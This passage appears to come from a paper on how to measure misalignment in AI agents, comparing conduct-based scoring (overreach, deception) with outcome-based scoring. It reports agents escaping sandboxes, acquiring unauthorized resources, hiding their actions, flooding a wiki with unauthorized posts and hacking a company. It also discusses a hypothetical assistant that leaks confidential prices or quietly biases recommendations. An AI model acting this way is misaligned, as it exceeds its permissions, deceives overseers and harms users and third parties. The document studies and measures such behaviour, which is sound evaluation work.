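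The working definitions from OpenAI and METR that the paper cites avoid this by judging conduct, whether or not harm follows. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, 2026, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and scores each for overreach and deception, neither of which measures damage. METR (2026) describes overreach as how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox or acquiring resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception covers the steps the agent took to hide this.

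The two approaches can give very different results. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A measure of disruption to the wiki's users would probably register very little, while a count of unauthorized posts would register all 17,000. Both approaches would flag the case examined in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

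The hindsight argument is strong against anyone who waits for a bad result and then calls it misalignment, but it has less force when the evaluator fixes the features, the time limit and the reference policy in advance. If an accident is just as likely under the reference policy, the outcome-level divergence for that accident is zero, so the agent isn't blamed for bad luck. Failed attempts are harder to detect this way. If the purchasing assistant emails Birch's price to a mistyped address, Alder never learns it, and a record of who knows what stays unchanged. Repeated runs would probably include some in which the email arrives. The evaluator could also record every email that contains a confidential price, since sending a message changes the world just as breaking a vase does.

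Judging an agent by its conduct also requires choosing a description, in this case a list of what the agent may do. Because METR uses the word "knowingly", an evaluator must again consider intent, relying on evidence such as the agent's written reasoning. An agent can also serve a side objective without exceeding its permissions. The purchasing assistant is allowed to recommend any of the three suppliers. If it picks Alder in 60% of close calls where the old assistant picks it in 50%, no single recommendation breaks a rule, and only a comparison of outcomes over many orders will reveal the preference.
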